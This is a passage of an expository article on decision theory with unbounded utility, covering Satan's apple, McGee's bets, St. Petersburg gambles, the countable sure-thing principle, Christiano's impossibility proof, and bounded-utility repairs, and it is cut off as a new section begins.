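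### Binding as a defence of decision theory

The defence of Eve relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Binding here has to mean having an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a whole plan. Strong willpower is not enough, because if Eve always follows standard decision theory, she cannot stick to a plan of stopping after a million slices. The theory requires her to take the next one.

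Meacham rejects the principle because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with more options, and her success there does not excuse a bad result in the original. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault if no theory could avoid the result without binding. But some theories can avoid it, and his example is cohesive decision theory, on which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do at the start. Eve could choose at the start to take only the first 100 slices, and then refuse slice 101 when it comes, without any special power to commit herself.

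Arntzenius and his colleagues can answer that Eve loses some apple and gains nothing by refusing slice 101, given that refusing it does not affect her later choices. Meacham anticipates a similar complaint, that an agent should do what is reasonable by their current beliefs rather than their initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility now. The two sides disagree about whether Eve should assess the slice in front of her or the strategy it belongs to. In the third case, the two assessments conflict at every slice after the planned stopping point.

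The Binding Principle also has an awkward consequence for causal decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. A second box always contains a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents are already settled, and they usually end up poorer than evidential decision theorists, who take only the first.

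In 2008, Arntzenius described a series of bets that leaves evidential decision theorists poorer, on average, than causal decision theorists. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten baseball games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether they will win it. Evidential decision theorists always back the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. They can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while causal decision theorists, who back the Yankees, can expect to gain $7.

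But evidential decision theorists who could bind themselves would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so under the Binding Principle this example no longer counts against their theory. Meacham notes that Newcomb's problem still counts against causal decision theory, because binding does not help causal decision theorists if the predictor acted before they were born.

### McGee's bets

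The philosopher Vann McGee published a version of the problem that involves probabilities in 1999. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss, an agent whose utility equals their winnings in dollars can accept or refuse each of infinitely many bets. The payoffs below are from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* (2008).

| | First tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected value |
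|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +1/4 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 | +1/8 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 | +1/16 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +1/32 |
| All the bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 4 also pays 45 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the later bets continue the pattern. Each bet is favourable by itself. Bet 1, for example, has an expected value of 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 = 1/4. The expected values add up to 1/2. But an agent who accepts all the bets loses 1 no matter when the first tails comes, because the win on one bet is always 1 less than the loss on the next. The only exception is a coin that lands heads forever, which has probability 0. Arntzenius and colleagues remove this exception by moving every payoff one toss earlier, so that bet 1 loses 1 if tails never comes.

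The table sums to 1/2 by rows and to −1 by columns. The two totals can differ because the positive entries and the negative entries both have infinite sums when weighted by their probabilities. An agent who takes only the first ten bets loses 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and wins 3,069 with probability 1/2,048. That rare prize raises the expected value to just under 1/2. With more bets, the prize gets larger and less likely, and an agent who takes all of them cannot win it.

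Some selections of bets have no definite expected value. Yudkowsky puts the value of the odd-numbered bets at 1/3, which is right if we add up the bets one by one. If we instead add up the tosses one by one, the running total keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and values near −7/6. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore say that this selection has no expected value, and they see no general way to compare such selections with others.

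McGee's bets are a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. The argument depends on what Arntzenius and colleagues call the Bet Agglomeration Principle, which is that anyone who judges each bet in a package favourable must judge the whole package favourable. An agent who accepts this principle and can see that the package is certain to lose judges it both favourable and unfavourable.

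The principle is sound for a finite package of bets. If each bet raises the expected gain whatever other bets the agent has taken, the agent can add them one at a time, and the expected gain rises at every step until the package is complete. This argument fails for an infinite package because the steps never finish. Satan's apple refutes the corresponding principle for deals that involve no chance, since each slice is a good deal but eating the whole apple is terrible. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that infinite Dutch books don't show that an agent is irrational, even when they are built from bets on a randomly chosen whole number. Arguments against unbounded utility that use a single gamble instead of a package of bets need a separate answer.

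A reader of *Trust in Bayes* objected that this gives up too much. The reader argued that if the expected value of a package can differ from the sum of the expected values of its bets, choosing each bet by its expected value is no longer reliable, and that bounding utility would make the two equal again. Bounding utility does stop McGee's bets, because the unlikely prize can no longer grow fast enough to offset its falling probability.

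Bounding utility does not stop the wider problem, since Eve's utility already lies between −10 and 1. Yudkowsky gives another bounded example, in which someone can trade $0.50 today for $0.75 tomorrow, then trade that for $0.875 the day after, and so on. No payment reaches $1, and a person who always accepts the trade never gets anything.

The defence works best when the agent decides about all of McGee's bets at once, since they can then refuse the whole package. An agent who is offered the bets one at a time and cannot commit in advance may accept every one and lose the dollar. Arntzenius and his colleagues regard this agent, like Eve, as rational but unable to coordinate their choices.

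They also consider giving each bet to a different person. Everyone then has a favourable bet, but the group is certain to lose a dollar. The same happens for people with bounded utility if each bet is split into smaller ones that risk only a dollar, each taken by a different person. Conversely, infinitely many friends, numbered from 0, can all gain by passing money among themselves, with no chance involved. If friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, and so on, everyone finishes a dollar richer.

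### Independent bets that add up

Perhaps choosing one bet at a time is safe if the bets are unrelated. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, gives conditions of this kind. At each time the agent chooses among finitely many sets of bets, which are fixed in advance and each have a well-defined utility. The events that settle one choice are independent of all the other events and decisions, and the overall outcome is the sum of the separate outcomes. Under these conditions, it seems plausible that the agent should maximise expected utility every time.

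Satan's apple does not meet the conditions, because the penalty depends on how many slices Eve takes and is not a sum of separate penalties. McGee's bets do not meet them either, because neighbouring bets depend on the same toss.

However, Pruss gives a counterexample of his own in *Expected utility maximization* (Pruss 2022). On each day n of an endless life, a person can pay 1/2 for a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ. The expected winnings are 1 each day, so the expected profit is 1/2. But the chances of winning on each day sum to only 1. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a person who always plays will with probability 1 win only finitely many times, and so will pay forever but receive only a finite amount.

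With probability 1, the player eventually wins for the last time. They then lose 1/2 each day, so after some finite time their losses exceed their total winnings. The result therefore doesn't depend on adding up infinitely many payments. The prizes also don't need to double each day. Pruss notes that it is enough for them to grow slightly faster than the number of the day, as long as the chances of winning shrink to match.

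The same thing happens if infinitely many people each get one chance to play, with person n facing the same choice as the player on day n. If they all maximise expected utility, with probability 1 infinitely many pay and only finitely many win. One reader thought any conclusion from this should rest on a large finite group, in which most people lose a little and the last few have a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

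Pruss gives a finite case in which the game lasts 200 days and a player has reached day 100. Playing every remaining day has an expected profit of 50, but the chance of winning anything is below 1/2¹⁰⁰, and without a win the player loses 50. Pruss finds it reasonable to stop. But in this finite game, always playing has a probability below 1 of losing money, since a single win would pay at least 2¹⁰¹. A player who stops is ignoring a very small chance of a very large prize, and the result about the endless game does not by itself justify that.

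## Gambles with unbounded value and the countable sure-thing principle

McGee's bets guarantee a loss only if an agent accepts infinitely many of them. An agent with unbounded utility can run into problems with just one or two gambles if they have infinitely many possible outcomes. The usual justification for maximising expected utility does not cover such gambles.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

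The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about gambles with finitely many outcomes. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski builds these gambles in steps. Every outcome counts as a gamble, and so does any probability distribution over a finite set of gambles. A coin toss between two coin tosses, for example, has at most four outcomes. However many times we repeat the step, the result has finitely many outcomes, so we never reach a gamble where we toss a coin until it lands heads and win a different prize for each possible number of tosses.

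The four axioms do not require an agent to treat infinite gambles in the same way as finite ones. Let G be a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes, all with utilities between 0 and 1. No finite mixture of outcomes is the same as G, so the axioms allow the agent to treat G as one more basic outcome and give it a utility of 50. The agent then values a fair coin toss between G and an outcome with utility 0 at 25, and values other mixtures in the same way. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, even though the agent prefers G to every possible outcome of G.

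### The sure-thing principle

To rule out such an agent, we need a principle that connects an infinite gamble to its possible results. A natural candidate extends Savage's sure-thing principle. In *The sure-thing principle*, Savage (1988) describes a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy it without knowing who will win.

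Suppose an agent would not prefer f to g after learning that some event happens, or after learning that it does not. By Savage's principle, the agent does not prefer f to g now. If the agent would also definitely prefer g to f in one of the two cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then the agent definitely prefers g to f now.

The same reasoning works for an election with three candidates, or any finite number, because we can split the possibilities one at a time. This never reaches infinitely many possibilities, so the infinite case needs its own principle, which Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, call the countable sure-thing principle. It applies to any list of events, finite or infinite, that exclude one another, cover every possibility and each have positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good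 overall. If B is also better given at least one event, then B is better overall.

The agent who gives G a utility of 50 violates this principle. It prefers G to a certain outcome with utility 1, even though that outcome is at least as good as every possible result of G.

The principle resembles statewise dominance but applies more widely, because B need not turn out better than A in every state. After learning which event has happened, the agent may still be uncertain how both options will turn out.

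### A gamble with no fair price

In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player has a 1/2 chance of winning no more than $2 and a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4. But the expected winnings are 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

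The encyclopedia adds that this is not strictly a paradox, because it involves no formal contradiction, although it seems absurd to pay millions of dollars to play. Combining the gamble with the countable sure-thing principle does produce a contradiction.

Russell and Isaacs imagine a woman called Lin who values every additional dollar as much as the last. She values gambles with finitely many outcomes at their expected winnings. She also respects statewise dominance, even for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. To work out what a St. Petersburg ticket is worth to her, they first truncate the gamble at n tosses, so that it pays nothing if the coin has not landed heads by then. Lin values the truncated gamble at

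1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + … + 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

The full gamble always pays at least as much as the truncated one, and sometimes pays more, so Lin values it at more than n dollars. This holds for every n, so the full gamble is worth more to her than any finite amount of money.

It doesn't follow that the ticket is worth an infinite amount. Suppose Lin owns a painting that is worth more to her than any finite amount. If she swaps it for the ticket, she is certain to receive a finite amount and end up worse off, so by dominance she prefers the painting. Anything else of certain value that she might offer for the ticket is worth either no more than some finite amount, which is too little, or more than every finite amount, which is too much. The only fair exchange would be for something equally uncertain, such as another ticket.

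A gamble can also lack an exact price simply because no available outcome has the right value. For example, a bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and no coin has that value. We could imagine adding such a coin to the possible outcomes. But we could not add an outcome worth exactly as much as the St. Petersburg ticket, because the same argument would apply to the new outcome.

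Russell and Isaacs therefore conclude that Lin's preferences do not fit any theory that gives each outcome a utility, calculates a utility for each gamble and then ranks gambles by the result, even if the theory uses a richer system of numbers for utilities. One paper they argue against is Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2021), which uses the surreal numbers, a system with a vast range of infinite and infinitely small values.

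Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives the gamble an infinite value using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. One of these is ω, represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. Ord multiplies each whole-dollar amount, from $1 upwards, by the probability of winning it, and adds the results in that order. The running total is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, rising by 1 at each power of 2. After n amounts it is log₂ n, rounded down, so Ord values the gamble at log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. The order matters, because adding up the gamble toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω.

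Neither number is a fair price by Russell and Isaacs's standard. An agent who traded a guaranteed outcome of either value for a ticket would be certain to regret it, since the ticket always pays a finite amount. Ord accepts this. His best guess is that in infinite cases we must give up the principle that no gamble is worth more than all of its possible outcomes, and he acknowledges that giving it up is a drawback.

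There is a further difficulty in comparing one St. Petersburg ticket with another. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, prove that a coherent agent cannot always be indifferent between gambles that have the same probabilities of the same payoffs. We can see why from three tickets that depend on a single series of tosses:

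- Ticket C ignores the first toss and plays the St. Petersburg gamble from the second toss onwards.
- Ticket D pays $2 if the first toss is heads, and twice as much as C if it is tails.
- Ticket E pays $2 if the first toss is tails, and twice as much as C if it is heads.

Tickets C, D and E each have a 1/2 chance of paying $2, a 1/4 chance of paying $4, and so on. But D and E together always pay exactly $2 more than two copies of C. If swapping C for D and swapping C for E were each worth nothing, an agent who adds up values would have to count both swaps together as worth nothing, even though they guarantee a gain of $2. Such an agent must therefore prefer D or E to C. The von Neumann–Morgenstern framework does not allow this preference, because it treats gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs as the same gamble.

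### Lin's two tickets

Russell and Isaacs show how Lin's preferences can cost her money. She owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A. Someone offers her $100 to exchange it for another ticket, B, which depends on a different coin. The round trip to make the exchange costs $50. Lin thinks B is as good as A, so she expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off.

When she arrives, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes B worth $16. The exchange would now give her $116, but she still doesn't know what A will pay, so she still values A above any finite amount. She keeps A and has spent $50 for nothing.

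Lin would have refused the exchange whatever B's result had been, because every possible result is finite. So she was certain from the start to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home, which means that staying at home statewise dominates going and keeping A.

The story does not depend on Lin being indifferent between the tickets. If she does not prefer B plus $50 to A, then she prefers A plus $50 to B, and the same thing happens when she starts with B and someone offers her A.

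Given any particular result for either ticket, Lin prefers the other ticket. The countable sure-thing principle therefore implies that she now prefers B to A and also A to B. She cannot strictly prefer each ticket to the other, so her preferences violate the principle.

Perhaps Lin should have predicted that she would refuse the exchange, which would have kept her at home. But Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which foresight causes the loss. B's owner will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to prevent it. The visitor will tell her what A pays, then offer her B in exchange for A and $100.

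Lin knows that if she allows the visit, she will accept the exchange whatever A pays, because only B will still be unresolved. She will then have B and be $100 poorer. She would rather have A and be $50 poorer, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit and avoid the information. But she could have done better by listening to the visitor, refusing the exchange, and keeping both A and her $50.

She could avoid both losses by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it whatever she learned, as Meacham's cohesive agents do. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up, since decision theory would then guide only her choice of plan and none of her later choices.

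### The two-ticket puzzle

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar puzzle, based on John Broome's version of the two-envelope paradox, in which the tickets' payoffs are linked. Ticket A pays $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32 and $4 with probability 21/128. After that, each payoff is double the previous one and three quarters as likely, so the expected payoff is infinite. Ticket B pays twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that it always pays $2 if A pays $1.

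If A pays $4, B has an expected payoff of 3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 2, or about $4.57. B also has the higher expected payoff given any other amount A could pay. An agent who values money as Lin does will therefore pay a cent to exchange A for B. But the probabilities are symmetrical, so A has the higher expected payoff given any amount B could pay. The agent therefore pays another cent to change back, and ends up with the original ticket and two cents less.

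In a two-round version, the agent never has to choose between gambles with infinite expected payoffs. The agent learns what A pays and can then pay a cent to receive the difference between B and A. The agent then forgets A's payoff, learns B's, and can pay a cent to receive the difference between A and B. Each deal has a positive and finite expected gain, but anyone who accepts both is certain to lose two cents. Arntzenius and colleagues find no mistake in the agent's reasoning in either round and, as in Eve's case, blame the loss on the agent's inability to bind their later self.

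### Christiano's impossibility proof

Lin's case assumes that she values money in a very particular way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proved that a contradiction follows from much less. Write A < B if the agent prefers B to A. Christiano showed that these three conditions cannot all be true:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never has both A < B and B < A.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on such that each Xₙ is worse than a fair coin toss between X₀ and Xₙ₊₁.
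- Dominance: if A₁ < B₁, A₂ < B₂ and so on, then a gamble over A₁, A₂, … is worse than a gamble over B₁, B₂, … with the same probabilities.

The second condition means that each outcome is more than twice as good as the last, measured from X₀. For someone who values every year of life equally, X₀ could be no extra years of life, and the later outcomes could be 1, 3, 9 and 27 extra years, and so on. The proof has five steps:

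1. Let G be a gamble that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. By unbounded utilities, X₀ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₁, X₁ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₂, and so on.
3. Replace each outcome in G with the coin toss that is better than it, and call the new gamble H. By dominance, G < H.
4. H gives X₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. The remaining probability of 1/2 goes to X₀.
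5. These are exactly the probabilities in G, so H is the same gamble as G. The agent therefore has G < G, which contradicts antisymmetry.

The proof does not depend on reordering an infinite sum of utilities. It only regroups probabilities, and their order makes no difference.

The proof does not assume that the agent has a utility function, or that its preferences are complete or transitive. It also doesn't require each outcome to be twice as good as the last. The same proof works if for each outcome there is a better one worth a 1% risk of falling back to X₀, and G gives its outcomes with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 × 0.99, 0.01 × 0.99² and so on.

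An agent could reject step 5 by distinguishing between gambles that have the same probabilities, as Seidenfeld and his colleagues' result suggests. But Lin's two tickets depend on different coins, and her preferences still violate the countable sure-thing principle.

The proof also assumes that the agent has preferences about G. A von Neumann–Morgenstern agent need not have them, but Savage's framework requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains that utility in Savage's framework must therefore be bounded if the states can be divided into infinitely many events that the agent does not treat as impossible.

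### Goods and evils of growing size

Christiano proved a stronger result for agents who recognise both goods and evils of unlimited size. It assumes only a weaker form of dominance, in which the agent compares a gamble with a single fixed outcome. If every lottery in a list is better than that outcome, a gamble over those lotteries must be better too, and likewise if every lottery is worse.

To see how the proof works, suppose the status quo has value 0 and a gamble K has these outcomes, continuing forever in the same pattern:

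| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | −3 | 9 | −27 | 81 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

The outcomes can be grouped in pairs, 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. In each pair, the bad outcome is three times as large as the good one but half as likely. Given that K ends in the pair 1 and −3, for example, its expected value is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. K is therefore a gamble over lotteries that are all worse than the status quo, so K is worse than the status quo.

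We can now leave 1 by itself and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. In each pair, the bad outcome is twice as likely but the good one is three times as large. The pair −3 and 9 has an expected value of −2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 9 = 1, and all the later pairs have positive expected values too. Grouped this way, K is a gamble over lotteries that are all better than the status quo, so K is also better.

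An agent can avoid the contradiction by giving up the weaker form of dominance. But it could then prefer every lottery in a list to the status quo and still refuse to let someone pick one at random.

Christiano also gave a version that replaces dominance with a principle about indifference. If every lottery in a list is exactly as good as some outcome, then any gamble over those lotteries is exactly as good as that outcome. Change the values in K to 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. If we pair 1 with −2, 4 with −8 and so on, every pair is exactly as good as the status quo, so K is too. If we instead leave 1 by itself and pair −2 with 4, −8 with 16 and so on, every pair is still exactly as good as the status quo. But K is then equivalent to an even chance of gaining 1 or staying at the status quo, which is better than the status quo and contradicts the first result.

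### Whether Lin is irrational

Russell and Isaacs argue that the defence of Eve by Arntzenius and colleagues does not excuse Lin. They accept that an agent may choose a dominated option when every option is dominated, as in Eve's case. But Lin could stay at home, an option that nothing dominates and that dominates what she does.

Arntzenius and his colleagues also defend agents who cannot control their later choices, like the player in the two-round game. Russell and Isaacs connect this defence to the "time-slice" view of rationality, which has rules for what a person should do at a particular time but none for how choices at different times should fit together. Brian Hedden, who defends this view, compares a person's choices at two times to those of two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who do badly together even though each chooses rationally. On this view, Lin was rational both to set off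 and to turn back, even though she wasted the fare.

Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence doesn't depend on infinity, so if it works for Lin, it also works for people who violate the finite sure-thing principle. Suppose the businessman would buy the property after hearing either election result, but prefers not to buy it while he doesn't know which it is. If he is going to hear the result before he decides, he may pay a small fee to avoid hearing it. He could have done better by listening, refusing to buy and keeping the fee.

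Philosophers often cite this sort of loss to argue for the finite principle. A time-slice theorist can excuse the businessman in the same way they excuse Lin, by pointing out that he chose rationally each time given what he expected to do later. So anyone who uses the time-slice view to defend Lin must also give up this argument for the finite principle. The only difference between the two cases is that Lin's question has infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs think such questions are quite ordinary, since nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything they might see.

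They also give an argument that does not depend on a series of choices, adapted from later work by Arntzenius. Suppose Lin has a friend with the same values and initial beliefs, who knows how B turned out but may tell her only what to do. It seems she should follow the friend's advice. But the friend will always advise her to keep A, and before she learns B's result, Lin would rather commit to the exchange.

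These arguments are for people who accept the finite principle, which some decision theorists, such as Lara Buchak, reject. Russell and Isaacs are also unsure about the countable principle, because it rules out some preferences that seem reasonable. In an example they take from Arntzenius and colleagues, Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough.

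## Bounded utility and the alternatives to it

An agent with unbounded utility must violate some attractive principle about gambles with infinitely many outcomes, or refuse to rank some of those gambles. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four kinds of repair: bounding the utility function, excluding some gambles, weakening the principles, and using numbers other than the reals.

Two choices help to compare the repairs. In the first, a person can have either 100 more years of happy life for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of a much longer but still finite life, and otherwise nothing. In the second, the person chooses between two St. Petersburg tickets based on separate coins. Ticket A gives 2 years of life with probability 1/2, 4 years with probability 1/4, and so on. Ticket B has the same probabilities, but each prize is one year longer. The person may learn how many years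 B gives before choosing.

| Repair | Keeps | Gives up | 100 years or the long shot | Ticket A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Countable sure-thing principle | Goods that add value without limit | 100 years | B at first; later it depends on B's result |
| Fewer gambles | Unbounded utility | A ranking of every gamble | Long shot, if the life is long enough | No verdict |
| Weaker principles | Unbounded utility, finite sure-thing principle | Countable sure-thing principle | Long shot, if the life is long enough | B at first, then A whatever B pays |
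| Hyperreal expected values | Unbounded utility, a value for each ticket | Countable sure-thing principle, continuity | Long shot, if the life is long enough | B at first, then A whatever B pays |
| Ordered lists of bounded numbers | Countable sure-thing principle, some infinite values | Continuity, unbounded finite values | 100 years, unless the long shot offers an infinitely better kind of good | As with bounded utility |

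### Bounding the utility function

If utility has an upper and a lower bound, the countable sure-thing principle follows from expected utility. When the possibilities are divided into countably many events, an option's expected utility is the sum, over all the events, of each event's probability times the option's expected utility given that event. With bounded utility, this sum is finite and doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If option B is at least as good as option A given every event, each term in B's sum is at least as large as the matching term in A's, so B's total is at least as large. If B is also better given some event of positive probability, B's total is larger. With unbounded utility, both totals can be infinite, so a larger term no longer guarantees a larger total.

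Suppose a person values n years of life at n/(n + 100). The 100 certain years are worth 0.5, while the long shot is worth less than a millionth, however long the life. Ticket A is worth about 0.062, so 6.6 certain years would be a fair trade for it. Ticket B is worth slightly more. If the person learns that B pays 3 or 5 years, they prefer A, and if they learn that it pays 9 or more, they prefer B. Unlike Lin's choice, this person's choice depends on the result, so the information is useful.

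The main objection to bounded utility is that some people do not value life this way. Yudkowsky, for example, holds that the utility function is "not up for grabs" and that he loves life without an upper bound. Bounding his utility would change what he wants in order to make decision theory work.

In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) gives an example he credits to McGee and others. A fair coin decides between a world with one happy person and a world in which 100 billion people are born. We can either give the lone person a chocolate bar if the first world results, or save 99 billion babies from a painless death if the second does. The other billion people in the second world will live happily whatever we choose. Let n happy lives be worth n/(n + 100), and let the chocolate add a millionth. The billion lives already bring utility so close to 1 that the other 99 billion add less than a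 ten-millionth. The chocolate therefore has the higher expected utility, which Goodsell finds ridiculous. Other bounded functions give the same result for large enough populations.

### Timidity, recklessness and intransitivity

Unbounded utility also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by 10 in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the probability of getting them. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹.

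Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three properties:

- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight decrease from p to q such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, some finite payoff y is good enough that y with probability p is better than x for certain.
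- Intransitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose an agent is not timid. Then, under some definition of a slight decrease in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the decrease. The agent can start with a guaranteed payoff and accept a series of such trades, reaching any positive probability p in finitely many steps because the interval from p to 1 is compact. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers the last gamble to the guaranteed payoff, so it is reckless.

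An agent who maximises expected value is reckless if and only if the value of payoffs has no upper bound, and is otherwise timid. The person who values n years at n/(n + 100) accepts the devil's first five trades, which leave them with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and refuses the sixth. Since 100,000 years already has more than 99.9% of the greatest possible value, no number of extra years could make up for another 0.1% cut in that chance.

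Timidity can also make a choice depend on unrelated events far away. The table adapts an example from Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023), which sets out Beckstead and Thomas's argument. The entries are numbers of happy lives.

| | Event 1 (99%) | Event 2 (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option X, nearby | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Option Y, nearby | 0 | 100,000 |
| Distant galaxy, whatever we choose | 100,000 | 0 |

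If n lives are worth n/(n + 100) and we ignore the galaxy, X is far better than Y, because X is worth almost 0.99 and Y is worth 0.01. If we include the galaxy, Y guarantees 100,000 lives, which are worth 0.999, while X is still worth less than 0.99. Y is then better, although nothing we do affects the galaxy.

Some timid theories do not bound value. For instance, an agent could round very small probabilities down to zero. But suppose two options have the same outcome unless an event whose probability is rounded to zero occurs, in which case one option is better. The agent treats the options as equally good, which violates even the finite sure-thing principle.

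An agent who is unsure whether value is bounded may still be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility, any nonzero credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless.

### Excluding some gambles

*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that an agent with unbounded utility can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but cannot also maximise expected utility over every infinite gamble. One response is to stop requiring agents to maximise expected utility over every such gamble.

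Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that unbounded utility is acceptable if extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. This still allows some gambles with infinitely many outcomes. For example, a gamble that pays utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on has an expected utility of 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. Finite mixtures of such gambles also have finite expected utility, but countably infinite mixtures may not. Mixing guaranteed utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces the St. Petersburg gamble. If we admit only gambles in which the good and bad outcomes each contribute a finite amount to the expected utility, the countable sure-thing principle holds among them for the same reason as with bounded utility.

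Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, makes a similar objection to Christiano's proof. He doubts that an agent's probabilities must allow every countable combination. He suggests that, as n grows, the probability of really being able to play n rounds of a St. Petersburg game should perhaps fall faster than the simplicity of the game's description would imply. He calls this a leverage penalty and is unsure how to make it work.

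A simplicity prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses that a shorter program can generate, does not supply the penalty. If an agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, a short program can pick a huge target utility at random and search for an outcome at least that good. The prior therefore gives a substantial probability to a St. Petersburg gamble in the agent's own utility.

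Christiano agrees that someone could reject his proof's assumption of preferences over all probability distributions. But he thinks our uncertainty already resembles a St. Petersburg gamble, at least about quantities such as the number of future happy people. He also doubts that a leverage penalty helps when utility depends on the whole universe. If one person could make a decision that affects an enormous number of people, there could also be an enormous number of people making ordinary decisions like ours. When their decisions are correlated, the total stakes are just as large. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should perhaps stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

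Some philosophers have tried to exclude these gambles on other grounds. Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that the offer need not be reliable. For example, if a player who wins a prize of 2ⁿ has only a 1/n chance of receiving it, the expected winnings are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is still infinite.

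Frank Hong and Martin Smith argue that we know some upper limit on what a gamble will pay, and that whatever we know has probability 1. On this view, we might know before the first toss that a coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, so the probability of 100 heads in a row is exactly 0. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, we can divide the board into infinitely many regions, each with positive probability. A gamble that pays 1/p for hitting a region of probability p then has infinite expected value.

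*Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility. The revised system admits the St. Petersburg gamble with infinite utility, but excludes a version in which every other prize is a loss. The post compares this to integration, where some functions have an infinite integral and others have none. A critic objected that excluding the cases that cause trouble is an easy way to avoid an impossibility theorem, and that people do have preferences about these cases. The author replied that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's. Even so, if tickets A and B both have infinite utility, comparing their utilities cannot show that B is better.

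None of these restrictions prevents recklessness, because the long shot has only two outcomes. Someone who values every year equally will give up 100 certain years for a one-in-a-million chance of more than 100 million years.

### Weakening the principles

A third group of theories admits all these gambles and keeps unbounded utility, but gives up the countable sure-thing principle. These theories usually keep stochastic dominance, which extends statewise dominance to gambles that depend on different events.

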